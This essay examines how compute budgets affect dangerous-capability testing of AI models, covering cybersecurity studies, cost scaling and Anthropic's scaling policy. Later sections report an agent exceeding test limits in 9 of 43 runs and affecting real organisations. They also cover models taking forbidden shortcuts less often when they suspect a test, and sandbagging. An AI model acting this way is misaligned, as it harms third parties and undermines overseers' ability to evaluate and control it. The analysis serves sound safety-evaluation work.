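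The disproof of the unit distance conjecture supports this conclusion. OpenAI had already released GPT-5.5 when a newer internal model disproved the conjecture in May. People then got GPT-5.5 to produce the disproof too, by asking it to list strategies and telling it to explore the promising ones. Brown guesses that a harness that automatically tried every strategy would have cost between $1,000 and $100,000. The people who steered GPT-5.5 knew that a disproof existed, which made their task easier. Even so, the public model seems to have had an ability that nobody had noticed when OpenAI released it.

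Companies also sell modes that use much more compute. The blog post *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine* reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1% on an ARC Prize test of abstract puzzles, while Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 45.1% at 100 times the cost. Evaluators would learn little about the more expensive mode from a safety test of the cheaper one alone. A company can assess such a mode separately, and Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) covers an earlier version of Deep Think. But customers can build something similar by running the ordinary model many times and choosing among its answers.

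Brown does not think compute improves everything. A person who has forgotten when Abraham Lincoln was born won't remember it by thinking for a week, and the same is true of a model without internet access. Sudoku is at the other extreme, because anybody who keeps trying random numbers will eventually solve it. When Brown asked a model to speed up the poker algorithms from his doctoral research, it made them about 1,000 times faster, but it failed, even with a lot of time, when he asked for a better algorithm than any in the literature.

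Dangerous tasks lie somewhere between these extremes. More tokens may help little if a task depends on practical laboratory skill, but a lot if the agent can test each attempt on a computer. Evaluators therefore have to measure how performance changes with the number of tokens separately for each kind of danger.

### Larger budgets in cybersecurity tests

The best early evidence came from a study that AISI and Irregular published in March 2026. Each tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of its private cybersecurity tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one pass through the agent's loop. Both used some form of context compaction.

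Until then, larger budgets had rarely changed the results, because models lost track of what they had done or could not recover from a mistake. The study found that with budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, recent models succeeded more often and solved some tasks for the first time. Older models also improved, but by less.

These runs were cheap. At the limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and always less than $60. Irregular paid less than $1 on average for its easier tasks, up to $20 for medium and most hard ones, and nearly $100 for a few of the hardest. At AISI's average, testing a model ten times on each of 100 tasks would cost about $10,000, which is very little for a company about to release a new model.

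Cost becomes a problem at larger budgets, because each additional gain of the same size requires doubling the budget again. After ten more doublings, the limit would be about 51 billion tokens. If costs rose in proportion, the same thousand runs would cost about $10 million.

The study covers only cybersecurity, and AISI notes that METR's results suggest the pattern may not hold for all software tasks. AISI also could not say exactly how much of the improvement came from the models and how much from the harness. It had enough runs to show that larger budgets help, but too few to measure the success rates precisely. The later study of seven benchmarks confirmed that the gain varies greatly between fields.

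An average score can also understate the danger, because an attacker may need only one success. If a model has a 5% chance of completing a task in each run, 14 independent runs give a 51% chance of at least one success and cost about $140 at AISI's average cost per run. Repeated runs would not help the attacker if the model averaged 5% because it always solves a few tasks and never solves the others, so evaluators have to publish results for each task.

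### Who can afford a large budget

Few people can spend $1 million on a single task, so whether to test what a model can do with that much depends on whom the threshold is meant to guard against. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one concerns people with basic technical training who want to make a known type of weapon. The higher one concerns a well-resourced team that wants to develop a new type. Anthropic's example is a programme with millions of dollars and staff with recent doctorates from top universities.

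A test budget of a few thousand dollars per task might be enough for the lower threshold but would be much too small for the higher one. Even at AISI's highest cost of $60 per run, $1 million would pay for more than 16,000 runs. A team with that much money could also easily afford Anthropic's attack on HAWK, which cost about $100,000.

A company can also watch for misuse. An attacker who spends $1 million through the company's own service gives it many chances to notice, and may lose access long before finishing the work. This protection disappears if the attacker steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or if the developer has published them. Testing with small budgets is therefore easier to justify when a company closely monitors a model's use than when anybody can download it.

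### Testing in the time available

Evaluators are limited more by the time before a release than by money. In September, METR (2026) published a summary of its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had given it access for ten business days, so no single run could last longer than about two weeks. METR ran only a few tests and relied mainly on what it already knew about trends and earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member.

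Evaluators also lack sufficiently hard tasks. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5 in June, it used 38 of its hardest software tasks to try to get a quick upper bound on the model's ability. The model did too well for METR to find one. A larger budget would not have produced one either, and METR said it would need more hard tasks. METR still judged from the wider evidence that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

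But an evaluator doesn't have to run every task with a huge budget. A cheap first round can show which tasks the model nearly completes, and the evaluator can spend heavily on those. If a run succeeds at a task that defines the threshold, the model has reached it and the evaluator can stop spending. Running many agents at once also fits more compute into a short period, as in the 88-hour Navier–Stokes run, though this helps less when each step depends on the one before.

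Companies can also delay a release, even when they face competition. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A pause of a few months would give Anthropic time for month-long test runs if it chose to do them.

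### Projections and safety margins

Brown suggests testing up to an affordable budget and using the results to project scores at larger budgets. He points out that scores in AISI's tests rose steadily over 100 million tokens instead of jumping, and he would like more research on the method.

A steady average is less reassuring in a safety test than on an ordinary benchmark, because success on a single task can rise steeply, and a single dangerous task may be what matters. No model finished The Last Ones with less than 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who counted complete attacks at 10 million would have recorded zero for every model and had no trend to extrapolate. Counting completed steps gives earlier warning if the remaining steps are not much harder.

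Another option is a safety margin, so that a company adds safeguards before the model reaches the threshold. Anthropic has had difficulty with this. An early version of its policy included a sixfold buffer to allow for growth in the scale of its models. In 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish this buffer. It could not predict the buffer confidently with its methods, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions.

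A margin for test-time compute would have to be much larger than sixfold. A sixfold increase raises the cost of a $60 run to $360, but a team with $1 million could spend more than 16,000 times the original amount. No one has shown that a projection is reliable over such a range.

### Falling prices and tests after release

An ability that only a few organisations can afford today may soon be cheap. Brown guesses that the cost of disproving the unit distance conjecture falls by a factor of 10 to 100 with each new release. If an ability costs $1 million and its price falls tenfold with each release, it will cost $10,000 after two releases, which take four to six months at the pace Brown describes.

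A company will presumably test each new model, but its older models can become more dangerous too. A price cut lets users buy more compute for the same money, and a better harness lets them use that compute more effectively. Neither changes the model, so a company that tests only before release may miss the added danger.

Users also learn things that evaluators had no time to find out. When OpenAI introduced a command that keeps an agent working towards a goal, some people started tasks that took more than a week. Brown recalls that they didn't realise how important the command was until those tasks had finished.

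A company could therefore repeat its tests after a large price cut, after a major improvement in harnesses, or when users report something the original tests didn't predict. If the model now crosses a threshold, the company can tighten the safeguards on its own service. It cannot take back weights that people have downloaded, so a large testing budget and a wide safety margin before release matter most for open-weight models.

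Anthropic's policy provides regular occasions for such tests, because the company promises a Risk Report every three to six months covering all its publicly released models. But the policy doesn't require Anthropic to repeat earlier tests with larger budgets. Testing more often can also lead to rushed elicitation. To avoid this, Anthropic extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six in 2024.

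### What Anthropic's policy requires

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current in early December. Its main text sets no token or spending limit for capability tests and no minimum standard of elicitation. An earlier version had a chapter on capability assessment, with a preliminary and a comprehensive stage. In the current version, Anthropic promises instead to publish its evidence and reasoning in the Risk Reports. It explains that AI is developing too fast for it to specify in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold.

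This is a reasonable argument against writing a fixed number into the policy, because a token limit that seemed generous in 2024 would be far too low now. It is a weaker argument against requiring the company to publish the limit it used, since outsiders otherwise can't tell whether a model stayed below a threshold on a budget of $10 per task or $10,000.

Elicitation has been a problem in practice. In 2024 Anthropic reported that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N, in which a model produces several answers and the evaluator keeps the best one. The company thought it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated its models, and it began to track such gaps. Best-of-N is one of the simplest ways to use more test-time compute, and any attacker could use it.

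Anthropic includes cost in one threshold, the one for automating AI research. A model can meet it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as "within a factor of 5". If a researcher costs $100 an hour, a system that does the same work for up to $500 would count. A model can also meet the threshold without replacing anyone if AI contributes to doubling the pace of progress.

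In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic training to make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model fell short of the higher threshold, which requires it to replace rare experts. The card's summary does not give a budget for either judgment.

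A more useful verdict would state what the model can do at a given cost. For example, a company might report that its model solved 12% of the tasks with up to $60 per run and ten runs per task, that the score was still rising by five points with each doubling of spending, and that attempts costing $10,000 each on the six most dangerous tasks all failed. Readers could compare those figures with the resources of the attackers they worry about, and update the figures when prices fall.

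AISI already tests frontier models at several compute budgets, using very large ones for the hardest tasks. It reports which tasks a model can solve at each budget, and how reliably, so that readers can tell whether a model failed because it is weak or because the test gave it too little compute. In a conference talk, Brown proposed that companies update their frameworks to account for realistic uses of large amounts of compute.

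### Conduct during a long run

All of these tests measure what a model can do, which is separate from what it does when nobody has asked it to cause harm. A weaker agent may go beyond its instructions even if a very capable one stays within them.

In August 2026, AISI reported on a capture-the-flag test of Claude Mythos 5. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the limits of the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. A score that counted only completed tasks would not have shown these actions.

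After the incident, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour in its models from "very low" to "low". It made the change in the September system card, citing uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

Short tests can miss bad conduct because it is rare. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing something seriously wrong at each step. In a test of 100 steps, the chance of seeing it is about 1%. Twenty such tests would find nothing 82% of the time. In a single run of 10,000 steps, the chance of it happening at least once is 63%.

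The chance may also change as the run goes on. A long run may reach a point where the agent has tried every permitted approach and failed, which may never happen in a short test. Context compaction could remove an instruction about what the agent is not allowed to do, and a test that ends before the first compaction could not reveal this. In a large team, an agent might act on a message from another agent that has misunderstood the task. Evaluators can create some of these situations directly, for example by starting a test from the saved state of a long run, but only if they anticipate them.

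Longer and more realistic tests bring risks. AISI had provided internet access because a real attacker would have it. After the incident, it paused its highest-risk cybersecurity evaluations and reconsidered how it designs tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute resumed most testing around the start of October, with tighter controls on internet access and live monitoring of every evaluation. Live monitoring becomes more demanding as runs get longer, because a person or an automated system has to watch the entire run.

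### Models that suspect a test

Evidence about a model's conduct is also weaker if the model can tell it is being tested. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was being tested in 96% of runs in one evaluation. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind that report, concludes that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

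A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that thought. Anthropic came closer to measuring whether the model acted on it in its own audits of Mythos 5.2, using tools that examine the model's internal state. In 43% of the transcripts, reviewers connected the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

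An evaluator can measure the effect by running the same test with and without a clue that it is a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) did this with a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line made almost no difference, with rates of 57% and 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative because the work took only a couple of days and the comparison used a single task. If the effect is general, a test that a model easily recognises could understate how often it cheats by a factor of about five.

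When a model is aware of being tested, good results are less informative than bad ones. A model that breaks a rule during a test is capable of breaking it, whatever it believed about the situation, but a model that behaves well may have done so because it expected to be observed. Ability tests have the same weakness if a model deliberately does worse than it can, which researchers call sandbagging. Success still proves ability, but failure could mean that the model can't do the task, needed more compute, or held back.

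A larger budget may help rule out the second explanation but make the third harder to rule out. A simulated company or laboratory has to remain convincing for as long as the agent works in it, and over several weeks the agent has many more chances to notice that something is artificial. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) listed among its limitations that models might be aware of evaluations more often than the company believes.

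Logs of real work partly avoid this difficulty, because a model has less reason to suspect a test. A company can collect them before a public release if its own staff use the model for long projects. Anthropic's policy includes a plan to keep records of all critical activity in its AI development and to have AI search them for concerning behaviour. Such records could show how a model behaves in the third week of a project, which no ten-day test can do. But the company would have to accept the risk of letting the model work on real systems before it knew how the model behaves over that long.
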